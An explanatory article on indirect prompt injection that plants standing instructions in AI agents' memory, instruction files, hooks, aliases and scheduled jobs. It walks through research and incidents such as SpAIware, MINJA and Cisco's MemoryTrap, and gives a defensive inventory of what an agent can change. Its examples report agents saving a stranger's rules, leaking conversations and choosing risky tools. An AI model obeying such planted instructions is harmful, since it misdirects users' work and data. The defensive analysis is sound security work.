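# Prompt injection that gives an AI agent standing instructions

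## How text an agent reads can become a standing instruction

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process, and the model follows them as though they came from someone with the right to give them. Since 2022, many of these programs have become agents, which run a language model in a loop with tools so that it can read, write and act as well as answer questions. An agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, such as web pages, emails, search results and database records. It works in sessions, which are bounded runs, and the program discards the conversation history at the end of each one. But the agent can save notes, settings and scheduled jobs that shape its later work. If it saves an instruction from something it read, that instruction can become a standing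 instruction, a rule the agent applies in later sessions without being told again. The original text may be gone by the time the rule takes effect.

Suppose an office assistant is an AI agent with access to the web, a mailbox, a notes file and a scheduler. An employee asks it to compare delivery prices, and one of the pages it opens is a courier firm's supplier profile. Between the price list and the opening hours, the firm has added three requests for any assistant that reads the page. The first is to record that "our usual courier" means this firm. This would create an alias, a stored mapping from a name or phrase to a person, address, command or source. The second is to follow the firm's update feed. This would create a subscription, a stored commitment to fetch content from a source repeatedly. The third is to make the firm the default choice for deliveries. This would change a default,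 the choice the agent makes when the user does not specify one.

If the assistant complies, an employee who writes "send this with our usual courier" three weeks later will hand the parcel to a firm nobody in the office chose. The feed is arguably worse, because it lets the firm put new text in front of the assistant whenever it likes. None of this looks much like an attack, since the firm doesn't ask for passwords and many honest suppliers would also like customers to remember them.

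### What the model receives

A language model doesn't store a record of one conversation for use in the next. If an agent seems to remember something, a program has fetched it from storage and given it to the model as text. Everything the model receives for a run is its context. OpenClaw is an agent that can keep its memory on disk, and its documentation page *Context* lists the main parts of the context. The system prompt holds the rules, the available tools, the time and the contents of some workspace files. The context also includes the history of the current conversation, tool calls, and tool responses, which contain the text returned by a web page, a file or a command. OpenClaw also counts attachments, summaries of older conversation, and wrappers that the model's provider adds and the user doesn't see.

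Some stored text enters an agent's context automatically. On the first turn of a new session, OpenClaw copies several user-editable files into the system prompt, including one for operating instructions and "memory" and one for the user's profile. A line in one of those files therefore appears alongside the developer's own rules.

All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. Developers use role tags to label each passage as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train the model to rank these roles in an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI calls its version the Chain of Command and gives each instruction an authority level. Tool responses rank low, so the model should use the information in them but never obey instructions they contain. OpenAI reports that this training makes models more robust to injections in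 tool outputs. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes the hierarchy as an expectation about behaviour that the architecture does not guarantee. A trained model will usually follow the ranking, but nothing outside the model stops it when it does not.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Since the wording never varied, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then tested a classifier on a short conversation about gardening in one model, gpt-oss-20b. It gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when all the tags were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user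 tags. The result therefore depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the tags. The same pattern appeared in other models when text that sounded like a user was inside a tool tag. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

Ye and colleagues' results suggest that models form some internal representation of who is speaking, but base it largely on cues such as style and wording, which whoever writes the page controls. Security people often make a blunter claim. In December 2025, David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions because it only ever predicts the next token.

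Not every possible design has this weakness. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes small models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, that take in system text and user text through separate streams, and reports better resistance to injection without any training on attacks. These are research prototypes, so anyone securing an agent built on an ordinary model should assume that all text enters through one stream, with no enforced separation between instructions and other text.

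### Indirect prompt injection

An indirect prompt injection is an attack in which the instructions reach the model inside content it reads rather than through its user's message. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was a user trying to get round a chatbot's rules. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves documents, someone with no access to the application can attack its user by leaving text where the application will find it. They showed this on Bing Chat, with instructions that human visitors to the web page could not see, and on mock applications of their own.

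The same paper also demonstrates a small version of the cross-session attack. The researchers gave a chat application based on GPT-4 a simple note store. In one session, an injected instruction made the application save part of the attack there. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from its notes, when it began following the injected instruction again. In another demonstration, a compromised model fetched new commands from the attacker's server before answering the user, roughly as the courier would get new instructions from its update feed. The payload in both cases was a pirate accent, and every tool returned prepared content, so the demonstrations show that these attacks are possible but not how often they happen.

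### From page to later action

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, turned this into a formal model in June 2026. Its most useful move is to separate what an agent has stored from what a given session loads. Let $P_s$ be the persistent state in session $s$: everything that survives a session and can affect a later one, including memories, files, databases and the settings of connected applications. A session normally looks at only a part of it,

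$$p_s = \mathrm{Access}(P_s),$$

and the program then assembles the context from four ingredients,

$$C_s = \mathcal{A}(I, H_s, p_s, q_s).$$

Here $I$ stands for the instructions of the system and its developers, $H_s$ for the history of the current session, $q_s$ for the current input, and $\mathcal{A}$ for the procedure that combines them. The full model also counts the steps within a session, since an agent may open a file halfway through a task. $P_s$ determines what can survive, but only $p_s$ can influence the model, so a hostile line in a file has no effect until a session opens the file.

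Xie and colleagues assume a weak attacker who can only place text where the agent will encounter it in normal use. The attacker cannot directly edit the persistent state, alter the context or the program, or force a later session to load anything. The attacker also doesn't need to know what the victim will ask later, or be present when it happens. To succeed, the attack must get through four stages.

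The first is injection. The assistant opens the courier's profile, and the page enters the context as a tool response.

The next step is the write, which Xie and colleagues call persistence, where something derived from the page ends up in $P_{s+1}$. The assistant might call its notes tool to save the alias, but many memory systems need no such call. *MemoryDojo* (2026) models an agent whose memory updates automatically at the end of every session, as $M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$, where $M_t$ is the memory after session $t$ and $\tau_t$ is the full record of that session, including tool responses. The update procedure $U$ may extract, merge or summarise, and the courier's request can enter memory along with everything else, without the assistant taking any step that looks like saving a rule. A safeguard that requires confirmation only when the agent calls a "save" tool would miss it.

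The text also doesn't have to be saved word for word. An agent might read a page written for visiting assistants and save a short note saying that the office's usual courier is a particular firm. That note no longer reads like a stranger's request. Unless the system also saved its provenance, a record of where the text came from and what it was derived from, a later reader can't easily tell it from something the office manager said.

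The third stage is incorporation, when a later session loads the note into its context. Xie and colleagues distinguish unconditional loading, where the program includes certain material by default, from conditional loading, which depends on a search, a file access or a tool call. If the program copies the assistant's notes file into every system prompt, the courier's alias will be present even in a session about holiday rotas. If the assistant searches its notes only when a question seems to call for it, the alias may go unread for months. Unconditional loading also unintentionally raises the text's authority. The text first arrived as a tool response, at the bottom of the hierarchy, but it now arrives inside the system prompt, at the top, without the role tag that marked it as a tool response.

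In the last stage, activation, the loaded text changes the agent's behavior in the way the attacker wanted. When the employee asks for the usual courier, the assistant books the firm. The session about holiday rotas reached incorporation but not activation, because the rule did not apply to anything in it.

The subscription goes through these stages a little differently, because the assistant writes a scheduled job that, each time it runs, fetches anything new the firm has published. Each run is therefore also a new injection, with text that did not exist when the assistant agreed to follow the feed, whereas an alias can do only what its wording allows.

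Schneider (2026), in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, imagines an injection in February that does its damage in April. Schneider observes that starting every conversation with a clean context, a common precaution against prompt injection, doesn't prevent the delayed damage. Each new conversation still loads the note that the injection left in memory.

### How far the comparison with web attacks holds

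Xie and colleagues took inspiration from stored cross-site scripting, a well-known attack on websites. Someone posts a comment containing a script, the site saves it in its database, and days later another visitor's browser opens the page and runs the script. The attack on agents is closely similar. The attacker submits harmful text through a channel open to everybody, the text sits in storage, and it later affects someone else. This comparison is probably the quickest way for a web developer new to agents to understand the attack, since it directs attention to the store and everything that reads from it.

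Cross-site scripting is a poor guide to fixing prompt injection. Browsers treat script and ordinary text differently by design, so a site can encode a comment so that the browser displays it without running it. David C makes the argument mainly about SQL injection, where an attacker smuggles database commands into a form field, and extends it to cross-site scripting. Both problems have proper fixes because the underlying software distinguishes commands from values, which a model does not reliably do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accepts that delimiters and labels are good practice, but they are not a hard boundary. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He would treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can induce it to misuse, and concentrate on limiting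 what it can do. The office assistant is such a deputy, because it has permission to write in the notes file and the courier can get it to use that permission on his behalf.

The analogy also fails in other ways. A stored script must stay mostly intact to run, but a stored instruction can still work after a summary has replaced all of its original words, so searching the store for the attacker's phrasing may find nothing. A browser also runs the script when the page loads, while an agent may never retrieve the note, or may retrieve it and disregard it. This makes the attack less reliable, but it also means that one clean run is weak evidence that the store contains no malicious instruction.

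### Authority, retention and adoption

Finding the line about the usual courier in the notes file does not by itself show an administrator that the assistant has been sending parcels to the wrong firm. Something may still be wrong even if it hasn't. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates three matters that people often treat as one when they call an assistant's memory "poisoned".

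Authority is the right to set rules for the agent. The office manager has it and may well make this firm the usual courier. The firm may only supply information. The assistant can take prices and opening hours from the firm's profile, but the firm has no say in how the assistant handles later requests, even though an employee told the assistant to read the page and the firm is the cheapest.

Retention means that the rule is in persistent state. Wang and colleagues count a rule as retained only if memory holds its trigger, target, effect and scope, though a paraphrase will do. A mention of the firm's name alone would not count.

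An agent has adopted a rule when a later decision uses the attacker's choice. Quoting the rule or mentioning it only to reject it does not count. In the four set-ups that Wang and colleagues tested, rules that agents had retained from outside content redirected between 59% and 76% of the eligible later trials.

Their example is similar to the courier one. An expense record names Northstar Travel as the recipient of a reimbursement. An imported note tells the agent to use Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and the agent keeps this as a default. The note then disappears. When the user later asks for a routine summary, the agent produces a complete and orderly one that names Harbor Clearing as the recipient, so anyone who checks only whether the task was done will miss the error.

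An unauthorised rule that the agent retains is a fault even if the agent doesn't follow it, because a differently phrased request or a change to the vendor's underlying model could set it off later. Adopting a rule is not a fault when it came from someone entitled to set it. An assistant that ignored every stored preference would do well in a security test but be of little use to the office. The difficult cases are those where it is unclear whether the rule was authorised. The threat model in *MemHarmBench* includes approval that the user gives unwittingly. An employee who clicks "yes" when the assistant offers to remember some supplier preferences has approved them, but may not know that a supplier wrote them.

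### Where memory poisoning is a wider term

Security catalogues file this attack under broader headings. OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, places it under ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning, in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the entry's co-lead describes the core issue as an agent that carries untrusted input forward. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a vendor's glossary entry, also uses the heading for the slow drift of an agent's stored knowledge through many small corruptions, and for leaks of stored data between customers.

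MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems lists this technique as *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080). MITRE divides it into Memory, where the agent adds instructions or preferences to its stored memory, and Thread, where they stay in a chat. MITRE's *Thread* notes that a chat thread can continue over several sessions. An injected instruction can therefore last beyond a working day without being written to memory. A separate entry, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099), covers the injection stage, in which an adversary places malicious content on the victim's system for an agent's tool to retrieve. That description fits a shared folder better than a supplier's own website.

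Memory poisoning also includes false facts. If the courier's profile gives a wrong price and the assistant saves it, later comparisons will be wrong even though nobody has given the assistant an order. The remedy there is to check whether the price is true. For a standing instruction, the check is instead whether its author had the authority to set the rule. Some cases are harder to classify, since "our usual courier is this firm" is phrased as a fact but works as an alias. One way to sort such cases is to ask what would make the sentence true. A price depends on what the firm charges, but the usual courier is whichever one the office has chosen, so a supplier can't make the sentence true by stating it.

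Two well-known attacks reach the agent's memory by other routes. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has partial access to the agent's memory or knowledge base and directly inserts a few records, fewer than one in a thousand. Each contains a trigger phrase, optimised so that the agent's search retrieves the planted records when the phrase appears in a request, while other requests proceed as normal. This is database tampering, and much of the defence against it is controlling who can write to the database. The courier has no such access, and the assistant writes to memory on its behalf.

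*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, called MINJA, that an ordinary user can carry out. For example, the attacker sends a medical agent a series of queries that lead it to store records of its own reasoning linking one patient's identifier to another's. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves those records as examples and looks up the second patient instead. The attack assumes that all users share one memory bank, which Dong and colleagues say is a common design. Without a shared bank, the attacker would first need something like a hijacked account. Giving each user a separate memory would therefore remove most of the opportunity for MINJA, but it would not protect the office assistant, because in that case the victim's own agent reads the page and saves the rule in the victim's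 notes.

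## Listing what an agent can change about its own future behaviour

The assistant could store the courier's request in a contact card, a scheduled job or a settings file instead of the notes file, and an administrator who checks only the notes would not find it. Anyone securing an agent should therefore start by listing its persistent state.

There are two good ways to find the entries. One is to run a session that uses every tool, restart the program, and compare the agent's files, databases and connected accounts with a copy made beforehand. This shows what the agent wrote, but misses anything else it could have written. The other is to open a new session with no history, have the program display the whole context, and trace each passage to its source. This shows what loads at the start, but misses what the agent fetches during a task and any settings that the program reads without passing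 them to the model. Going through the list of tools closes some of these gaps. A tool called "remember" belongs in the inventory, and so does a general tool for editing files or running commands, because it can often change the same files that "remember" does.

Each entry then needs answers to five questions.

- Who can write it? This includes colleagues, administrators, other programs, and anyone who can send an email or edit a shared folder.
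- Can the agent write it unaided, or does a person have to approve the change?
- When does it load? It may load in every session, only when a search retrieves it, or only when the agent opens a particular file or uses a particular tool.
- How much authority does the model give it? Text in the system prompt outranks text in a tool response, and the program enforces some settings whatever the model decides.
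- Can the user see it, and would the user notice a change?

Product documentation answers many of these questions, but it goes out of date quickly, so the only safe course is to check the version that is running. In August 2026, OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* listed AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, USER.md and MEMORY.md among the files that enter the system prompt automatically. A July version of the list also had TOOLS.md and HEARTBEAT.md. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an academic lab's guide, instead describes an agent that opens MEMORY.md itself because of an instruction in AGENTS.md.

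### Instruction files and saved memories

An instruction file is a text file of rules that the agent loads along with the user's request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has CLAUDE.md. Several other coding agents use AGENTS.md, and OpenClaw adds SOUL.md for the agent's persona and tone. People usually write these files and the agent usually writes its own saved memories, but others may be able to write to either.

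Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, as it stood in September 2026, describes Claude Code's instruction files in unusual detail. An organisation, a user and a project can each have a CLAUDE.md, and a user can keep a private one for a single project. Files in the working directory and the directories above it load when the session starts. Those in subdirectories load only when Claude reads something there, and some rules load only when Claude opens a file whose name matches a pattern, so a test that doesn't open the right files will miss them. An instruction file can import other files, which can import more, up to four steps away. These all load at launch, so they belong in the inventory too. The first time a project imports something from outside its own directory, Claude Code asks the user to approve it, since somebody else may have added the import to a shared project.

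Automatic memory is on by default in Claude Code, and Claude decides what to save. It keeps an index called MEMORY.md, with one line for each memory, and puts the details in separate files. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, load in every session, and Claude opens the detailed files only when it needs them. The courier's alias would be short enough to fit in the index line. When Claude saves memories, the user sees a message such as "Saved 2 memories", and can open the files at any time. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, so a memory can remain after the transcript showing how it was created is gone.

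Files that do similar jobs can have different authority. CLAUDE.md reaches the model as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not follow it strictly. OpenClaw puts AGENTS.md in the system prompt. OpenClaw describes its files as user-editable, but the agent can normally edit them too, because they are in its working directory and it has file-editing tools unless the operator's policy restricts them.

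Products also differ in what they do when several instruction files exist. Claude Code combines every CLAUDE.md that applies. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, loads only one type of project instruction file per session, and .hermes.md takes precedence over AGENTS.md, according to the company's *Which File Does What?*. If an attacker got the agent to create a .hermes.md in a project whose rules were in AGENTS.md, those rules would stop loading. An inventory should therefore include files that the agent would load if they existed.

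Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents in April 2026. Claude Code was not among them because Anthropic had not published its source. Five of the 13 had no memory that survived a session, which makes sense for the four designed only for benchmarks, where each task should start afresh. Aider loads a configuration file that the user writes. Cline and Gemini CLI let the model write its own standing rules, Cline with a tool that creates rule files and Gemini CLI with one that appends lines to an instruction file called GEMINI.md. Both load these rules into the system prompts of later sessions. In Codex CLI, a background process extracts memories from recent sessions with one model and consolidates them with another, without the agent ever deciding to remember anything. Searching the tool list for anything like "save" would therefore find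 the mechanism in Cline and Gemini CLI but miss it in Codex CLI.

Rombaut counts OpenHands among the five agents without persistent memory, reasoning that it loads project instructions but never writes or updates them. That classification is reasonable for comparing designs, but a security inventory can't rely on it. Coding agents routinely edit project files, and if the instructions are in the same project, only file permissions or a sandbox will stop the agent from editing them.

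Rules can also move between products. Cline reads rule files made for Cursor and Windsurf as well as its own. Claude Code's set-up command includes the relevant parts of Cursor and Copilot rules in the CLAUDE.md it generates. A rule that one agent saved could therefore direct another, and the file containing it may not show where it came from.

### SpAIware and ChatGPT's memory

The best-known attack on saved memories targeted ChatGPT. In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could get ChatGPT to save false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security problem. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) reports that OpenAI had introduced the memory feature that February and extended it to Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users at the start of September.

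In June, Rehberger demonstrated a worse attack, SpAIware, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When a user of the macOS app asked ChatGPT about an untrusted web page, the page induced it to save a memory containing an instruction. The instruction was to include an image from the attacker's server in its replies, with the text of the conversation in the image's address. When the app fetched the image, which could be invisible, the server received the text. Every new conversation loaded the memory, so the leak continued long after the user had left the page.

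OpenAI released a fix in September 2024 that stopped SpAIware from stealing conversations through the macOS app. OpenAI already had a check on image addresses, but it ran in the user's app, and the macOS version had shipped without it. Rehberger stressed that an untrusted page could still get ChatGPT to store a memory, and he advised users to review their memories regularly. The inventory entry for memory therefore stayed the same, since the fix changed neither who could write a memory nor when it loaded.

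### Settings, hooks and aliases

Some persistent state affects an agent without passing through the model. Permission settings determine which commands the program runs without asking. Hooks are commands that the program runs automatically at fixed points, such as before each prompt. Anthropic recommends that administrators use settings and hooks for anything that must hold regardless of what Claude decides. Both are stronger defences than a written rule, but an attacker who can change them doesn't need the model to follow an injected instruction.

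A Claude Code project can carry its own settings file, which any contributor with commit access to the repository can modify, according to Check Point Research. Tenable found that the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, which attacks package registries, already targets similar files. It searches a developer's home directory for the configuration files of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and other assistants, and adds a hook to each one it finds so that it runs again whenever the developer starts a session. The worm does this without prompt injection, but an agent with a file-editing tool may be able to edit the same files.

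Users also create permissions, often with a single click. Rombaut notes that OpenCode's approval prompt offers "Always Allow" next to "Allow Once". The inventory should record where the program stores the user's choice and how long it lasts.

Settings can also contain aliases. OpenClaw's operator can give a language model a short name, and when someone enters a name without its provider, OpenClaw checks for an alias first. Changing the alias would make the same name select a different model. Similarly, changing the address on the "accounts" card in the office assistant's address book redirects every message that an employee sends to accounts.

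Cisco demonstrated an attack on Claude Code that used several of these places together. The user asked Claude to set up a code repository. Claude offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user approved. The installation ran a script, which the package manager, npm, allows by design. The script overwrote the MEMORY.md of every project on the machine. It also changed the global hook settings so that a command ran before every prompt and added its output to Claude's context. It then added an alias to the user's command line so that typing "claude" would start the program with automatic memory on, even if the user had disabled it.

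Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude did so on every prompt. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to keep a secret API key, Claude recommended a source file that would go into the shared repository and gave no warning.

A script running with the user's permissions wrote the changes, and Claude never had to follow instructions from a web page, so this was not strictly indirect prompt injection. The case still shows the risk of a partial inventory, since someone who had listed only the memory files would have cleaned those and left the hook and the alias in place. OWASP's post on the case, which it calls MemoryTrap, treats memory, hooks and local configuration together as the agent's trusted operating environment.

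When Cisco tested Claude Code, it put the first 200 lines of the memory file into the system prompt. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which lowered their authority, but the memory index still loads in every session. According to Cisco, Anthropic regards the user of the machine as fully trusted, intentionally allows scripts running as that user to change settings and memories, and holds users responsible for vetting the packages they install. This is a normal position for desktop software, but it means that any program the user runs can write to the agent's memory.

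### Tool preferences

A tool preference is a default for which tool the agent uses, such as one email service over another. In March 2026, Xu, Zhu and colleagues measured in *From Storage to Steering* how strongly a preference stored in memory affects an agent's choice of tool. They took 36 tools from each of two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and made a safe and a risky version of each tool. The system prompt favoured the safe version, and the risky one was labelled harmful. The researchers then put a preference for the risky version into memory, cleared the conversation and gave the agent an ordinary task.

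The three models, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of trials. They never used it when their memory was empty or held only harmless records. Xu and colleagues also stored preferences about the order of steps, such as making a transfer before the audit that should come first. These worked less often, in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials.

Typing a correction into the conversation did not stop the agent from returning to the risky tool whenever a later task retrieved the memory. Burying the preference among 100 harmless records lowered the attack's success rate only to 91.7% for the most resistant model. Summarising the text before saving it had a larger effect, because only 61% to 64% of the preferences remained in the summary, but every preference that remained still worked.

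These rates are for a preference that is already stored or that the attacker has given the agent directly. They don't measure how often a web page would get one stored. The default system prompt also included an instruction to put stored preferences ahead of default guidelines. Without that sentence the rate was still at least 94.4%, so the instruction doesn't explain the whole result.

Xu and colleagues then tried keeping the developer's rules and the user's preferences in separate stores, with an instruction that the rules take priority. On LangChain, this cut the attack success rate to 8.3% for GPT-5 mini and 2.8% for Claude, but only to 63.9% for Gemini. On LlamaIndex, the rates were 5.6%, 58.3% and 100%, in the same order. The authority column of an inventory therefore has to be based on tests of the model in use, not just on the priority stated in the system prompt.

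### Scheduled jobs, archives and summaries

A scheduled job stores a task and a time to run it. When the job runs, there may be nobody at the screen, and the stored text replaces the request a user would normally type. Bau Lab describes separate OpenClaw prompts for scheduled tasks and for the heartbeat, which wakes the agent about every 30 minutes. The inventory should record each job's text and any sources the job reads, since a job that reads a subscription will take in new material on every run.

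A retrieval store is a collection that the agent searches, such as a mail archive, a document library or a database of earlier work. An attacker can often add to it even if the agent has no write tool, because anyone who can send an email can put text in the mail archive. The text loads only if a search finds it, and it should then have the low authority of a tool response. Search order also matters, because a false entry in the store the agent searches first could stop it from ever looking at a better source. Prometheus, one of the agents in Rombaut's survey, searches its memory first and uses its knowledge graph, a structured map of the code, only as a fallback.

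Old conversations can also affect what an agent does later. OpenCode saves whole sessions, including every tool output, so that the user can resume them. Resuming a session after a week reloads the web pages the agent had read, along with any instructions in them.

Long conversations can outgrow the amount of text a model can take in. Many agents then have a model replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and OpenCode do this automatically when the conversation reaches a set length, and Cline also lets the model choose when to compact. The summary can contain an instruction from a page that is no longer in the context. In Aider, the summary overwrites the older messages, which makes the instruction's source harder to find. OpenHands keeps the originals and only changes what the model sees. Gemini CLI asks the model to check its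 summary for lost information, but this check isn't designed to catch a stranger's request that the summary makes look like the user's.

Compaction can also remove an injected instruction if the summary leaves it out. This gives an attacker a reason to get the instruction into a file such as the project's main CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code rereads from disk after each compaction.

### Attacks on persistent state in OpenClaw-like agents

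*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, June 2026) tested complete products. Its benchmark, SafeClawArena, has 406 tasks, 60 of which concern persistent state. Each task ran in a fresh container with a real agent platform. The platforms were OpenClaw, the reference; NemoClaw, which adds some separation between processes; and SeClaw, a slimmed-down variant with more security features.

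Twenty of the 60 tasks resemble the courier's attack. The user asks the agent to process outside content, such as an email or a README file, that contains short directives, such as an instruction to include secrets. The researchers then restart the agent and hold a second, harmless conversation to check whether the directive survived and still affects the agent. In ten tasks, a Skill, which is an installable add-on containing instructions and sometimes code, writes to the memory file directly without involving the model. Another 20 tasks contain no hostile instruction. The user asks the agent to read a configuration file and save the key findings, and the agent saves the passwords with them. In the last ten, a Skill changes the agent's configuration to disable security controls.

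The share of the 60 tasks in which the attack succeeded varied widely by platform and model.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 78.3% | 80.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 71.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 40.0% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 18.3% | 31.7% |

These figures mix four quite different problems, so none of them measures the chance that a web page will take over an agent's memory. They also seem to count text that survived the restart but had no effect on what the agent did. Niu and colleagues score each task from 0 to 1, taking off 0.4 if the planted content persists and 0.6 if it influences later behaviour. NemoClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 had an attack rate of 18.3% and an average score of 0.93. If every one of those attacks had influenced behaviour, the average could not have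 been higher than 0.89, so in some of them the planted content must have persisted without influencing behaviour.

A list of security features can overstate how well an agent is protected. SeClaw audits the agent's memory and can roll it back to an earlier snapshot, but this lowered the average attack rate across the three memory categories by only about one percentage point. Over all 60 tasks, SeClaw's average was 45.3%, against 55.7% for OpenClaw. Most of that gain probably comes from SeClaw's narrower configuration format, which rules out six of the ten configuration attacks by design. Those six attacks make up 10% of all the tasks, close to the overall improvement of 10.4 percentage points. Removing something the agent could change seems to have helped more than monitoring what it could still change. The improvement did not extend to every model, since the attack rate for Claude Opus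 4.6 rose from 10.0% on OpenClaw to 31.7% on SeClaw.

### The office assistant's inventory

The table below completes the inventory for the office assistant, assuming a fairly typical set-up in which the notes file loads in every session. It orders items by reach, meaning how many later tasks an item can affect, and then by how quietly they load. The third and fourth columns cover how easy each item is to change, which doesn't affect the order.

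Permission settings come first because they apply to everything the assistant does and never appear in its context, although the assistant cannot change them. Testing should begin with the notes file, the highest item the assistant can change without asking anyone. The mail archive comes last, even though any stranger can write to it, because a message there has no effect until a search finds it. The order depends on the set-up. For example, if the assistant searched its notes only when a question required them, the notes file would fall several places.

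| Rank | Item | Who can write it | Can the assistant write it alone? | When it loads | Authority | What an employee can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permission settings | The administrator | No | Every session, outside the model's context | The program enforces them | A settings page that few people open |
| 2 | Notes file, including aliases such as "our usual courier" | Employees and the assistant | Yes | Every session | High, as part of the system prompt | The file, if they open it; no notice when it loads or changes |
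| 3 | Instruction file | The office manager and the assistant | Only with an employee's approval | Every session | High, as part of the system prompt | The file's name at the start of each session |
| 4 | Tool and supplier preferences | Employees and the assistant | Yes | Any task with a choice of tool or supplier | That of a user's stated wish | A list in the settings, and the choice itself in the result |
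| 5 | Scheduled jobs | Employees and the assistant | Yes | At the set time, often with nobody present | That of a user's request | A list of jobs and their past runs |
| 6 | Contacts | Employees and the assistant | Yes | When a message or booking uses the name | The mail tool uses the stored address as it stands | The address, before the message goes |
| 7 | Summary of a long conversation | The program, from everything in the conversation | Yes, automatically | The rest of that session, or when someone resumes it | That of earlier conversation | Nothing, unless the program displays it |
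| 8 | Mail and document archive | Anyone who can send an email or share a file | Yes, but an outsider doesn't need its help | When a search finds the item | Low, as a tool response | The source, if the assistant names it in its answer |

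## Recognising disguised requests to remember, rename or prefer

An inventory shows where an agent could store a rule, but somebody also has to notice when a stranger asks the agent to store one. The courier firm made its three requests fairly openly, addressing them to any assistant that read the page. A more careful firm would word them as information that any business might publish.

### Where the requests appear

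A busy person would probably skim past all of the following requests. A supplier's terms might list "ordering conventions" that define "standard delivery" as that supplier's own service. If the assistant adopts the convention for the whole office, the supplier has created an alias. A contact might write on a profile page that they prefer to receive invoices at a new address, which is a normal thing to want but changes the address book. A search tool might return a price with a note that its source replaces all earlier sources. A software guide might include, among the genuine installation steps, one that adds a line to the agent's instruction file.

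Forcepoint, a security company, has a longer list of carriers that includes support tickets, email footers, chat messages, knowledge base articles and PDFs with hidden text, according to IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*. An attacker could use them to plant a false supplier, support contact, internal procedure or approval chain. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* gives the example of a line in an agent's notes stating that one person's requests "have already been approved". The line looks like a record of a past decision, but it works as permission for every later request from that person.

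Forcepoint demonstrated the hidden-text version on a travel assistant. A separate browser tool downloaded a page's HTML, another program extracted all the text, visible or not, and the model received the result as plain text. A hidden sentence led the assistant to store a fake booking provider as a useful fact and later recommend it. Extraction had removed the formatting that hid the sentence, so nothing in the model's input showed that human visitors wouldn't see it.

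Many of the injections that researchers have found on public websites are hidden. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed 15,387 injections, about 70% of them in places that a browser doesn't display, such as comments, metadata and the headers that a server sends with a page. People who wrote injections also hid text in the displayed part of the page by making it tiny, placing it behind other elements or giving it nearly the same colour as the background.

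Hidden text does not prove that its author wants to harm the reader's agent. Khodayari and colleagues classed 4,093 of the injections as data protection, in which site owners told AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted work. A reviewer can infer from hidden text that the author was probably writing for machines, but still has to work out what the author wanted those machines to do.

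### Why wording cannot settle it

An office manager has the authority to tell an agent "From now on, use X", but a supplier who puts the same sentence on a web page does not. A filter that examines only the sentence cannot tell the two cases apart, and it would also miss a supplier who describes itself as the office's usual courier. Forcepoint's method for scoring risky memories therefore treats "from now on" as only one signal, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. Other signals include the memory's source, whether it introduces a new vendor or domain, and whether the user confirmed it.

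Text that openly gives orders to AI agents can be harmless. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, opens with an instruction for AI agents to treat its attack examples as educational and not to follow them. An agent can reasonably use this instruction as information about the page, and it applies only while the agent is reading that page.

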